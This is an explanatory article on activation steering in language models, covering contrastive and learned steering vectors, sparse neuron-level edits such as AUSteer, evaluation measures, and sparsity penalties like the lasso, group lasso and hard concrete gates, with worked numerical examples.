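# Learning sparse interventions on model activations to control language model generation

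## How editing a model's activations changes its text

A large language model produces text one small piece at a time, and for each piece it computes many thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. Activation steering changes some of these numbers while the model runs to alter the text, for example by making it less toxic or changing its topic. The model's trained weights do not change. Some steering methods shift every number in an activation vector. A learned sparse intervention changes activations in only a few parts of the model, and training on examples determines how large the changes are and often which parts they affect.

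*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares steering with two older ways of adapting a model: fine-tuning, which changes the weights, and prompting, which changes the input. An edit to activations lasts only while an operator applies it, so the operator can turn it off or down between requests. But the operator needs access to the model's internal computation, which a chat website does not provide.

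### From a prompt to the next token

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the usual vocabulary size as 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that the model learned in training. The list has 768 entries in the smallest GPT-2 model and thousands in larger models.

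The embedding then goes through a stack of layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block. Every block computes a vector of the same length and adds it to its input. The residual stream at each token is the running total, so after any layer it equals the embedding plus everything the blocks have added so far. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) writes out this sum in full.

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the two kinds of block. An attention block has several parallel heads. Each head computes a weight for the current token and every earlier one, forms a weighted sum of vectors from those positions, and adds the result to the current token's residual stream. Only attention moves information between positions. A feed-forward block processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector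 by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores to probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

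An activation is the vector that the model computes at a given layer and token, either in the residual stream or inside a block. In work on sparse edits, "neuron" commonly means any single number in such a vector, but Ferrando and colleagues use the word only for the numbers inside a feed-forward block, after the nonlinear function.

A toy model with four numbers per activation shows what an edit does. Suppose the prompt is "The soup was" and the residual stream at the last token after a middle layer is h = (1, 2, 0, 1). Only three tokens can follow. The score of "tasty" is the first number plus the third, the score of "awful" is the second number, and the score of "cold" is the fourth. The one layer left before the scores has a single feed-forward neuron, which subtracts the second number from the first and, if the result is positive, adds it to the third.

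Without an edit, the subtraction gives −1, the neuron adds nothing, and "awful" is the most likely token. Adding the shift v = (1, −1, 0, 0) at the middle layer changes the vector to (2, 1, 0, 1). The subtraction then gives 1, and the third number rises to 1.

| Edit | Vector after the last layer | Scores: tasty, awful, cold | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 2, 0, 1) | 1, 2, 1 | 21%, 58%, 21% |
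| v | (2, 1, 1, 1) | 3, 1, 1 | 79%, 11%, 11% |
| 2v | (3, 0, 3, 1) | 6, 0, 1 | 99%, 0.2%, 0.7% |

Without the last layer, the same shift would have raised the probability of "tasty" to only 58%. The rest of the gain comes from the later neuron, and doubling the shift triples what that neuron adds. Real models have dozens of layers after the edit, and attention also carries the edit's effects to later tokens, so the result is much harder to predict. A fixed vector such as v is called a steering vector, and its multiplier is called the strength.

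### Where the edit comes from

The quickest way to get a steering vector is to average the model's activations over texts that show the wanted behaviour, then subtract the average over texts that do not. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, did this with pairs of multiple-choice prompts that were identical except for the final answer letter, which stood for the behaviour in one prompt and its opposite in the other. The subtraction therefore cancelled most of what the two prompts had in common. In their method, contrastive activation addition (CAA), the mean difference is added to the residual stream of one layer at every token after the user's prompt. When asked whether people should eat only dessert, Llama 2 7B Chat produced text calling it a great idea with the sycophancy vector added at strength 2, and text advising against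 the diet at strength −2. The effect varied with behaviour and model. In the 13B version, adding the corresponding vector at strength 1 raised the average probability of the "corrigible" answer, the one that accepts correction by humans, from 0.57 to 0.83, but the average probability of the sycophantic answer fell from 0.63 to 0.60.

CAA refined activation addition, an earlier 2023 method that used the difference in activations between only two prompts. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes an experiment that still uses a mean difference, adding it at layer 40 at every token.

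The weights of a linear classifier trained to tell two groups of activations apart give another direction, the one that best separates the groups. In *Inference-Time Intervention* (ITI), Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained one classifier per attention head of LLaMA-7B on true and false answers to questions. The best head's classifier was right 83.3% of the time on held-out answers, while many others did no better than chance. They ranked the heads by this accuracy and shifted only the outputs of the top ones, 48 in their chosen setting. For the direction of the shift, the classifier's weights worked less well than the mean difference, which Li and colleagues used in most of their experiments. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, a combined score for truth and informativeness rose from 30.5% to 34.8% with the classifier's direction and to 42.3% with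 the mean difference.

Both recipes use only activations, and neither requires measuring how the shift affects the later layers, where much of the effect arose in the toy model. Gradient descent through the frozen model takes those layers into account. A program adds a trial vector to the activations, runs the model on a training text and computes a loss, a number that is high when the result is far from the goal. Backpropagation applies the chain rule backwards through the layers to find the slope of the loss with respect to each entry of the vector. The program then changes each entry slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process. The model's weights are used in the calculation but never change.

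Learned vectors came before CAA and ITI. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, looked for a vector z that would make GPT-2 produce one particular sentence. They chose z to maximise Σ log p(xₜ | x₍₍earlier₎₎, z), the summed log-probability of each token of the sentence given the tokens before it. The results depended heavily on where they added the vector. Vectors added at layer 6 or 7 of 12 scored above 99 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with the target that runs to 100. Vectors added at the embedding scored 34, and those added after the last layer scored 7. Representation finetuning, introduced in 2024, trains a more flexible edit. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives the formula for its best-known form, LoReFT, which replaces an activation a with a + Rᵀ(Wa + b − Ra). The matrix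 R picks out a few directions, W and b supply new values along them, and everything outside those directions stays the same.

Edits can be trained without a particular target text. In *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025) train edits at many layers together so that, at each layer, activations on unwanted text come to resemble those on wanted text. Earlier methods fitted each layer's edit separately, although an edit at layer 5 changes the inputs to the edit at layer 6.

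In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models and found that learned edits generally balanced wanted effect and damage better than edits without training. But training does not always help. In *AXBENCH*, a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), a plain learned vector did worse than a mean difference.

Learning an intervention takes longer than fitting one with simpler methods. With 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences, Rodríguez and colleagues needed 4 seconds to fit a version of ITI that uses the classifier's direction, and 16 seconds for Lin-AcT, which rescales and shifts each neuron by a formula. Their own joint training took 564 seconds for 1,000 steps. Backpropagation also uses more memory than CAA, which needs only forward passes. But learning can work with less data. CAA needs a set of contrasting examples, whereas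 *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* reports vectors trained on one example that worked on many other inputs, though how well they worked depended heavily on the example chosen.

Fine-tuning also uses the gradient, but to change the model's weights, either all of them or, in low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a small set of added matrices. Rodríguez and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter by reinforcement learning for comparison, which took 5,940 seconds. The two approaches overlap, because adding a constant vector at a layer has the same effect as changing a bias, a constant that many networks already add. Li and colleagues released a Llama 2 model with their shift stored as a bias. A constant shift therefore barely slows the model.

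Directions can also come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. Its encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds a bias and sets small results to zero. This gives each feature a strength, which is zero for most features. Its decoder has one direction per feature, multiplies each direction by the feature's strength and adds up the products. Training pushes this sum towards the original activation while limiting how many features are active at once. The sum never matches the activation perfectly, and the difference is called the reconstruction error. Training doesn't specify which features to find, so a language model usually labels them afterwards, based on the texts on which each is active. To steer with a feature, one can add its decoder direction to the activation, as with any other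 steering vector.

### Measuring the result

Evaluating an edit means checking whether it produced the wanted change and what else it changed. To measure toxicity, Rodríguez and colleagues have the model continue 1,000 prompts sampled from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings, and report the percentage of continuations that an automatic classifier flags as toxic. They do the same with the 2,546 prompts of TET (Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity), which provoke toxic text far more often. The classifier flagged 3.9% of unedited Qwen-7B's continuations on RealToxicityPrompts and 25.2% on TET.

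A low toxicity rate can be misleading because gibberish also counts as non-toxic. When Rodríguez and colleagues applied CAA to all layers of DeepSeek-7B, the toxicity rate on RealToxicityPrompts fell from 4.3% to 0.07%, but two other measures showed that the model had stopped working.

One measure was perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to each token of a text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Rodríguez and colleagues compute perplexity on a fixed set of 20,000 Wikipedia sentences, so it measures how well the edited model still predicts ordinary prose but does not directly measure the fluency of the model's own output. For DeepSeek-7B, perplexity rose from 8.5 to over 1,000.

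The other was accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and problem-solving in 57 subjects. Rodríguez and colleagues give the model five solved examples before each question. DeepSeek-7B's accuracy dropped from 48.3% to 23.1%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Scores from different papers may not be comparable. Panickssery and colleagues, for example, cut the questions to two options and report the average probability of the right answer.

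Style and topic are harder to count, so researchers often use a second language model to judge them. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate answers from 1 to 10 for how much of the target behaviour they showed. Such ratings include the judge's errors. Li and colleagues compared their judge models with human readers and found that the models slightly overrated truthfulness and underrated informativeness.

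For the AxBench score, which Wu and colleagues introduced, a judge rates each response 0, 1 or 2 on the presence of the target concept, relevance to the user's instruction, and fluency. In Yang and colleagues' wording of the scale, a concept rating of 0 means that the concept is absent, 1 that it appears in part, and 2 that it is clear. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is 3 divided by the sum of their reciprocals. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, compared with an ordinary average of 1.67. If any rating is zero, the score is zero, so a fluent answer that ignores the concept and a string of repeated words both score zero.

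The lowest score above zero is 1, which a response gets when all three of its ratings are 1. An average below 1 over many responses therefore means that some of them received at least one rating of 0, and an average of 0.5 means that at least half of them did.

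## What "sparse" means for an edit, and the case for it

A sparse edit changes only a small share of what it could change. Researchers measure that share in neurons, in attention heads or layers, in features of a sparse autoencoder, or in tokens. An edit can be sparse by one of these measures and dense by the others.

### Four kinds of sparsity

An edit is sparse in neurons if it leaves most of the numbers in the activations unchanged. For example, *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) changes at most 100 numbers in LLaMA2-7B-Chat, whose 32 feed-forward blocks together output 131,072 numbers at each token.

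Sparsity in heads or layers is coarser than sparsity in neurons. ITI's 48 heads output 128 numbers each, so the edit changes 6,144 neurons. CAA edits one layer, which has 4,096 neurons in Llama 2 7B. *LinEAS* (2025), the joint training method of Rodríguez and colleagues, can train for both kinds of sparsity at once, using one penalty that removes the edit from whole layers and another that removes it from single neurons in the remaining layers.

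An edit that is sparse in features changes only a few units of a sparse autoencoder. *YaPO* (2026), for instance, trains a steering vector with one entry per feature instead of one per neuron. Even so, an edit to a few features usually changes many neurons. Suppose a feature has the decoder direction (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5) and the edit raises its strength by 4. The activation then changes by (2, 2, −2, 2), so editing one feature changes all four neurons.

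An edit can also be sparse in neurons but dense in features. If the autoencoder's other three directions are (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5), (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), adding 2 to the first neuron alone is the same as raising the first three features by 1 and lowering the last by 1. Real autoencoders have far more features than neurons, but an edit that is sparse in one can still be dense in the other. For this reason, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, classify steering with learned features as a dense method.

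Finally, an edit is sparse in tokens if it acts at only a few positions in the text. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) separates the choice of when to edit from the choice of which neurons to edit. Earlier conditional methods compute a number between 0 and 1 at each token and multiply the whole steering vector by it. The edit can vanish while the text is harmless, but wherever it acts, it changes every neuron in the layer.

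Sparsity and low rank are different restrictions. A low-rank edit moves activations along only a few directions, but each direction can involve every neuron. LoReFT with a single direction, for example, has rank one but normally changes the whole vector. An edit that independently rescales 100 neurons and leaves the rest unchanged is sparse, but it needs 100 directions. *Neural FOXP2* (2026), which steers models towards Hindi or Spanish, applies both restrictions by pushing activations within a low-rank subspace and then discarding any change outside a chosen set of coordinates.

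A sparse edit can be larger than a dense one. Adding 10 to a single neuron gives a change of length 10 (the square root of the summed squares), while adding 0.01 to each of 4,096 neurons gives a change of length 0.64.

### The argument for editing few neurons

The case for sparse edits rests on three premises. The first is that, for any given goal, some coordinates of an activation help, some make no difference and some do harm. The second is that changing coordinates that don't help causes side effects. The third is that researchers can find the helpful ones from data.

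The idea that single coordinates help or harm is hard to reconcile with a common view of how networks store concepts. *Superposition* means that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions representing them must overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give an example with one neuron and two concepts in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. The neuron's value is +1 when only concept A is present, −1 when only B is present, and 0 when neither is. A later layer can read off both concepts unless they occur together, which also gives 0. If each concept appears independently at 1% of tokens, they occur together at only 0.01%, so sharing the neuron rarely causes ambiguity. But an edit that raises the neuron's value to add A will also suppress B.

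Overlap also affects edits to whole directions. Three concepts can share two neurons if their directions lie at 120° to each other. Raising one concept by 1 lowers the reading of each of the others by ½. This weakens the others when they are present but does no harm when they are absent, because the nonlinear function sets negative readings to zero.

A concept can also be spread over several neurons without any superposition. Shi and colleagues take two concepts that have one neuron each and rotate their directions by 45°, so that both neurons respond to both concepts. Because the directions are still at right angles, an edit along one of them changes only one concept, but an edit to either neuron changes both. With or without superposition, then, the neuron is the wrong unit for a precise edit, which is a reason to look for features instead.

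In real models, this applies to some neurons more than others. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which studied the idea in small trained networks, reports that the same layer often contains both neurons with one clear meaning and neurons with several. It adds that neurons in the first feed-forward layer of language models are often extremely mixed in meaning.

Some computations depend on few neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, after "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on this preference, then set each neuron outside the top group to its average value. Keeping about 200 feed-forward neurons unchanged preserved nearly all of the preference, while setting only those neurons to their average values removed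 nearly all of it.

However, the number needed depends on where in the model the edit is made. These neurons are inside the feed-forward block, before its second matrix mixes them. When Arora and colleagues used the block's outputs instead, they needed about 100 times as many outputs as neurons with the standard ranking method.

They also tried 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" In most cases, rescaling one neuron switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state. Agreement and capitals are narrow tasks with one-word answers, though, and toxicity or writing style may involve many more neurons. There is some evidence that sparse edits can also work for refusal, a broader behaviour. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) found that vectors for steering refusal kept most of their effect after losing 85–96%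 of their coordinates.

### AUSteer: editing single neurons

Feng and colleagues tested whether some coordinates of a single activation are more useful than others. They took the output of one attention head in layer 27 of LLaMA2-7B-Chat, edited every fourth of its 128 coordinates one at a time, and scored the model on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions.

The unedited model answered 70.52% of the questions correctly. Editing the whole head raised this to 71.56% with ITI and to 73.70% with SADI, an earlier method that rescales activations. Editing only one of the head's numbers, number 84, raised it to 74.53%. Editing some of the other numbers lowered accuracy. Editing four helpful numbers together gave higher accuracy than editing number 84 alone, and adding two harmful ones reduced it.

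Picking the best of 32 results favours lucky ones unless the final score comes from new questions. Feng and colleagues scored their methods on the full test set of 3,270 questions, and they describe no separate set for choosing the number. Picking the best result could by itself explain the 27-question lead over SADI, but the 131-question lead over the unedited model is much harder to explain that way.

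One explanation for why coordinates have different effects is the matrix that comes after the activation. Multiplying a vector x by a matrix gives Σ xᵢwᵢ, where wᵢ is the matrix's i-th column, so each coordinate scales one column, and each column favours different tokens. On a question whose answer was "yes", raising coordinate 84 made "yes" more likely, while raising coordinate 44 or 100 favoured irrelevant or wrong tokens. But one can write the same sum in any rotated set of coordinates, and some of those coordinates would also help and others harm, so mixed effects alone don't show that neurons are the right units. Coordinate 84 may also mainly correct a bias towards "no", which would raise accuracy without making the model any better at finding answers.

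A better test is whether a few neurons can provide most of the benefit across many tasks. Feng and colleagues built AUSteer for this, and it selects neurons by counting, without training. It uses up to 1,000 pairs of texts, such as the same question with a correct answer and with a wrong one. For each neuron, r⁺ is the share of pairs in which its value is higher with the correct answer, and r⁻ is the share in which it is lower. The neuron's score is the larger of the two. A neuron that is higher in 900 of 1,000 pairs scores 0.9, and one unrelated to correctness scores about 0.5. The score ignores the size of each difference, so it doesn't favor neurons in late layers, which have larger values.

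AUSteer then edits the k neurons with the highest scores. It multiplies a neuron's value by 1 + αr⁺ if r⁺ is larger than r⁻, and by 1 − αr⁻ otherwise, where α is the overall strength. The best values of α ranged from 8 to 100 across tasks and models, so these edits are sparse but large. With α = 10, the formula multiplies a neuron's value by 10 if r⁺ is 0.9 and by −8 if r⁻ is 0.9. At these strengths, the update reverses the sign of every neuron whose value is usually lower with the correct answer, although Feng and colleagues describe it as preserving the sign of the activation.

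They compared AUSteer with earlier methods on three models, capping k at 100. The table gives average accuracy on five tasks, three on commonsense reasoning and two on arithmetic word problems. SADI had the highest average of the earlier methods on all three models.

| Method | LLaMA2-7B-Chat | Gemma2-9B-it | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 56.01% | 78.21% | 78.64% |
| SADI | 59.49% | 82.05% | 80.80% |
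| AUSteer on attention heads | 59.64% | 82.83% | 83.21% |
| AUSteer on feed-forward blocks | 61.34% | 83.96% | 81.50% |

The gains are uneven. On Gemma2, about 70% of the improvement over the unedited model comes from one task, COPA, a set of 500 questions about causes and effects. Accuracy on it rose from 77.4% to 97.6%. AUSteer also reduced toxicity more than SADI did on LLaMA2 and Qwen3, but on Gemma2 it reduced it slightly less than a method that uses a sparse autoencoder.

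Feng and colleagues tuned k and α for each task, and again they don't mention using separate data for the full search. But they also tested settings chosen on only 100 validation examples, and the average on LLaMA2 was 61.03%, still well above SADI's. Any tuning on the test questions can therefore explain only a small part of the gain on that model.

Accuracy depends heavily on the choice of neurons. When Feng and colleagues edited random neurons in Gemma2 instead of the selected ones, average accuracy fell from 83.96% to 79.08%, less than a percentage point above the unedited model. Replacing the counting rule with selection by the size of the activation difference, as SADI does, lowered accuracy only to 83.12%.

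These results are in some tension with those of Arora and colleagues. AUSteer's feed-forward version edits the block's output, where Arora and colleagues needed far more neurons to account for a behaviour. Editing a few coordinates may be enough to push a model towards right answers even where the model's own computation uses many.

### Side effects of unneeded changes

Fereidouni and colleagues give two reasons to leave some neurons unchanged. Shifting a neuron that carries no information about toxicity disturbs the model without making the text less toxic. If a neuron does carry such information but already has a value typical of harmless text, pushing it further moves the activation away from values the model normally produces. In their experiments, skipping both kinds of neuron gave equal or lower perplexity at the same toxicity.

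AUSteer got worse as it edited more neurons, which is evidence against its way of weighting many neurons but not against dense edits in general. On COPA with LLaMA2, accuracy was 82.8% with fewer than 100 neurons, 73.2% with 500, and 70.8% with 1,000, the same as with no edit. Feng and colleagues conclude that broad edits bring in harmful changes. However, AUSteer's scoring rule gives even an irrelevant neuron a score of about 0.5, so the method changes that neuron at least half as strongly, relative to its value, as the best neuron. A mean difference barely shifts an irrelevant neuron, and CAA, which uses mean differences, reached 75.2% on the same task while changing 4,096 numbers.

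Leaving most neurons alone also doesn't protect abilities that depend on the neurons that do change, because one neuron can serve both the target behaviour and ordinary tasks. To address this, *CANS* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) rescales all feed-forward neurons by different amounts. The change to neuron j's multiplier is proportional to gⱼ / (Fⱼ + λ), where gⱼ measures how much scaling the neuron promotes the wanted words, Fⱼ measures how much scaling it disturbs the model's predictions on general text, and λ is a constant that prevents extreme values.

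If we ignore λ, a neuron with benefit 3 and cost 6 gets a change of 0.5 units, while one with benefit 1 and cost 0.5 gets 2 units. A sparse method that ranked neurons by benefit alone would choose the first and do more damage for the same effect. On Qwen3-4B, CANS cut the success rate of harmful requests from 15.5% to 1.75% and lowered average capability scores by 1.11 points. A dense edit can therefore have modest side effects if it takes costs into account.

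### Finding the useful neurons

The random-selection result for AUSteer shows that useful neurons for a known task can be identified from data. *From Heads to Neurons* (2026) describes a stricter test, on models that process both images and text. The experiment kept the chosen neurons fixed on new benchmarks, used 20% of the new examples to relearn how strongly to scale each neuron, and scored the result on the other 80%. The chosen neurons still did better than random ones, so they were useful beyond the data used to select them.

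A fixed set of neurons may still be the wrong target, because a neuron's usefulness can change from one token to the next. Fereidouni and colleagues compared two ways of selecting neurons without training. One selects neurons whose values reliably differ between wanted and unwanted text, and edits them whenever steering is on. The other checks each neuron at every token and edits it only if its current value is more typical of unwanted text. Checking the current value worked better in seven of eight combinations of model, task and steering method. Using both checks gave the largest reduction in toxicity, from 6.52% to 0.48% on Gemma-3 4B.

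Neurons also affect each other. Ernst and colleagues studied English-to-French translation in Llama 3.2 3B and used gradients to estimate how much editing each neuron would raise the score of the correct word. They edited neurons from the 16 with the highest estimates, but editing some of these neurons lowered the score. When they edited two neurons in different layers together, the best result needed a different strength for each. A ranking that scores neurons one at a time cannot account for such interactions, but training can adjust the whole set together.

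## Penalties and gates that switch off parts of an edit

Training can adjust thousands of neurons together, but gradient descent alone almost never leaves one of them unedited. If an edit has one shift per neuron, nearly every shift has some slope in the loss, so it moves away from zero even when it barely helps. To get a sparse edit, researchers add a penalty, and the program minimises

loss(θ) + λ · penalty(θ)

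where θ is the list of all the numbers in the edit and λ sets the price of using them. A zero in θ has to mean "no edit". For a shift it already does. A multiplier leaves a neuron alone when it equals 1, so methods write it as 1 + θ or penalise its distance from 1.

### Counting the changed parts

The most direct penalty is the number of entries of θ that differ from zero, known as the L0 norm:

‖θ‖₀ = Σⱼ 1[θⱼ ≠ 0]

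The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A shift of 0.01 adds as much to the penalty as a shift of 10, so the penalty measures only how many parts the edit changes.

Gradient descent cannot use this count, as Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017) explain in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*. Lowering a shift from 0.30 to 0.29 leaves the count the same, so the penalty has a slope of zero there. The count jumps at zero, so it has no slope at that point. Trying every combination is also infeasible, because n entries have 2ⁿ on–off patterns. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 attention heads, so there are about 10³⁰⁸ ways to choose even which whole heads to edit.

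### The L1 penalty and soft-thresholding

The usual substitute for counting nonzero parameters is the L1 penalty, or lasso, which uses the sum of their absolute values, λ Σⱼ |θⱼ|.

The L1 penalty can set entries to exactly zero because its slope stays at λ however small a positive entry becomes. A squared penalty, λθ², has slope 2λθ, which shrinks as θ approaches zero, so it makes entries small but rarely makes them exactly zero. Under the L1 penalty, an entry stays at zero unless moving it would lower the loss by more than λ per unit.

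Suppose an edit adds shifts to four neurons in each of two layers. Without a penalty, training would settle on (0.90, −0.30, 0.05, −0.02) in layer A and (0.15, −0.12, 0.04, 0) in layer B. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the loss rises by half the squared distance from these values. If z is the unpenalised value of an entry and τ is the weight of the penalty, the best new value x minimises

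½(x − z)² + τ|x|

For positive x the slope is x − z + τ, which is zero at x = z − τ. That solution is positive only if z is greater than τ. Negative entries behave the same way with the signs reversed, and any entry between −τ and τ becomes zero. The resulting rule is soft-thresholding:

ST(z) = sign(z) · max(|z| − τ, 0)

With τ = 0.10, layer A becomes (0.80, −0.20, 0, 0) and layer B becomes (0.05, −0.02, 0, 0).

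A language model's loss is far more complicated, so a program has to apply the rule repeatedly. Each time, it takes an ordinary gradient step on the loss, ignoring the penalty, and then soft-thresholds the result, usually with τ equal to λ times the step size. Methods that alternate in this way are called proximal methods. *Structured sparsity through convex optimization* (2011) points out that many penalties have a simple formula for the second step, which makes these methods particularly efficient.

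Plain gradient descent does not produce exact zeros when the L1 penalty is simply added to the loss. At each step the penalty moves every nonzero entry towards zero by a fixed amount, say 0.01. An entry at 0.004 that has no effect on the rest of the loss goes to −0.006, back to 0.004, and so on. Soft-thresholding at 0.01 would set it to zero and leave it there. Smaller steps make these swings smaller but don't end them. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) says the resulting coefficients are very small but not exactly zero, and that proximal methods are usually preferable for this reason. A program that uses plain gradient descent needs another way to set entries to zero, such as keeping only the largest ones.

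### Removing whole layers or heads

Soft-thresholding left layer B with two tiny shifts, so the edit still has to run in both layers. The group lasso can remove a whole layer at once. It sorts the entries into groups, such as layers or attention heads, and penalises the length of each group:

λ Σ_g √d_g · ‖θ_g‖₂

Here ‖θ_g‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries in group g, and d_g is the number of entries. The factor √d_g makes groups of different sizes comparable. If every entry in a group has absolute value c, the group's norm is c√d_g and its weighted penalty is c·d_g, the same as under L1.

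The absolute value has a kink at zero, and this is why the lasso can remove single entries. The length of a group has a kink only where all of its entries are zero. *sparsegl* (2022), which describes software for fitting these penalties, traces the removal of whole groups to this kink. The matching rule multiplies the group by a single factor:

z → max(1 − τ/‖z‖₂, 0) · z

If the group's length is less than τ, the factor is zero and every entry in the group becomes zero. Otherwise, the group's length shrinks by τ and its direction stays the same, so no individual nonzero entry becomes zero.

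Combining the two penalties can give zeros at both levels. *A note on the group lasso and a sparse group lasso* (2010) proposes this combination, the sparse group lasso, because the group lasso gives no sparsity within a group. LinEAS uses the same pair of penalties. The exact rule for the combined penalty is to soft-threshold first and then apply the group factor. With four entries per layer, √d is 2, so a rate of 0.10 for both penalties gives a soft threshold of 0.10 and a group threshold of 0.20.

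| Penalty | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0.90, −0.30, 0.05, −0.02) | (0.15, −0.12, 0.04, 0) |
| L1 only | (0.80, −0.20, 0, 0) | (0.05, −0.02, 0, 0) |
| group only | (0.71, −0.24, 0.04, −0.02) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| both | (0.61, −0.15, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |

For the last row, layer A has a length of about 0.825 after soft-thresholding, so the group step multiplies it by 1 − 0.20/0.825, or about 0.76. Layer B's length is 0.054, which is below the 0.20 threshold.

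Whether grouping helps depends on where the useful neurons are. In *The Benefit of Group Sparsity*, Huang and Zhang (2009) proved that, for linear regression, the group lasso beats the ordinary lasso when the true nonzero entries are concentrated in a few groups. If the useful neurons are scattered thinly over all layers, a penalty on layers cannot remove any layer without losing some of them.

### Shrinkage and refitting

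These penalties also reduce the size of the entries that remain nonzero, an effect called shrinkage. In the example, the largest shift shrank by about a third, from 0.90 to 0.61, and the second largest by half, from −0.30 to −0.15. This changes the direction of the edit as well as its size, because the first shift was three times as large as the second and is now about four times as large. Applying the edit at a higher strength would restore the size but not the direction.

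Shrinkage also makes λ harder to choose. A higher λ removes more entries but also weakens those that remain. No general formula predicts how many will remain, so researchers try several values. Louizos and colleagues note that the L0 count doesn't cause shrinkage, because it adds the same penalty for every nonzero entry, whatever its size.

A common remedy is refitting. Once the penalty has selected which entries stay nonzero, the program fixes that selection, drops the penalty and trains the surviving entries again. In the example, this gives (0.90, −0.30, 0, 0) for layer A. However, Rodríguez and colleagues saw no improvement from refitting LinEAS and left the step out. This may be because a smaller edit disturbs the model less, so some shrinkage is useful.

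### Random gates

Louizos and colleagues train against the expected L0 count. They write each entry as a value times a gate, θⱼ = vⱼzⱼ, so that the count is the number of gates that are on. If each gate is on with probability πⱼ, the expected count is Σⱼ πⱼ, which has a slope, unlike the count itself. For example, ten gates with probability 0.30 have an expected count of 3, and lowering one probability to 0.29 reduces it to 2.99.

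The rest of the loss is still a problem, because it depends on the flips, and backpropagation cannot pass through a flip. One can estimate the slope by comparing the loss over many random flips, but the estimates are very noisy. Louizos and colleagues replace the coin with the *hard concrete* gate, a random number between 0 and 1 that is often exactly 0 or exactly 1. With their settings, a program draws it in three steps:

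1. Draw u at random between 0 and 1.
2. Compute s = σ((log u − log(1 − u) + log α) / β), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and β = ⅔.
3. Stretch and clip the result: z = min(1, max(0, 1.2s − 0.1)).

Training adjusts log α, and a higher value opens the gate more often. The second step gives a number strictly between 0 and 1. The third step stretches that range to run from −0.1 to 1.1, then sets anything below 0 to exactly 0 and anything above 1 to exactly 1. When the gate is between 0 and 1, its value changes smoothly with log α for a given u, so backpropagation can compute a gradient.

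With these settings, the probability that a gate is nonzero is about σ(log α + 1.6), and the penalty is λ times the sum of these probabilities. After training, each gate takes the fixed value min(1, max(0, 1.2σ(log α) − 0.1)) instead of a random one.

| log α | Chance of a nonzero gate during training | Gate after training |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 20% | 0 |
| 0 | 83% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 99% | 1 |

The penalty depends on log α, not on the value v, so it does not shrink the surviving values. A half-open gate halves the value it multiplies, but training can double v to compensate. A single gate can also control a whole head or layer, which serves the same purpose as the group lasso. However, the random gate values used at every step add noise to training.

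Louizos and colleagues designed these gates to remove weights and neurons from networks, not to edit activations. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, the gates reduced the layers from 784, 300 and 100 neurons to 266, 88 and 33, and the reduced network had an error rate of 1.8%.

### Target text and low-rank edits

Penalties and gates work with any differentiable loss. The simplest one for steering is the cross-entropy of a target text, which is the negative of the summed log-probability that Subramani and colleagues maximised. *ReFT* (2024), which introduced representation finetuning, trains edits with this loss and no sparsity penalty. Later papers on sparse edits use its main method, LoReFT, as a baseline.

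In LoReFT's formula, a + Rᵀ(Wa + b − Ra), the matrix R has one row for each direction being edited, and the number of rows is the edit's rank. Such an edit is low-rank but not sparse. For example, take the activation a = (1, 2, 0, 1) and a single direction R = (½, ½, ½, ½). The current value along this direction is Ra = 2. If the learned formula Wa + b gives 4, the edit adds 2 × (½, ½, ½, ½) = (1, 1, 1, 1), which changes all four neurons. The edit would be sparse in neurons only if most entries of R were zero, and no term in the loss encourages zeros. The only constraint on R is that its rows have length one and are at right angles to each other.

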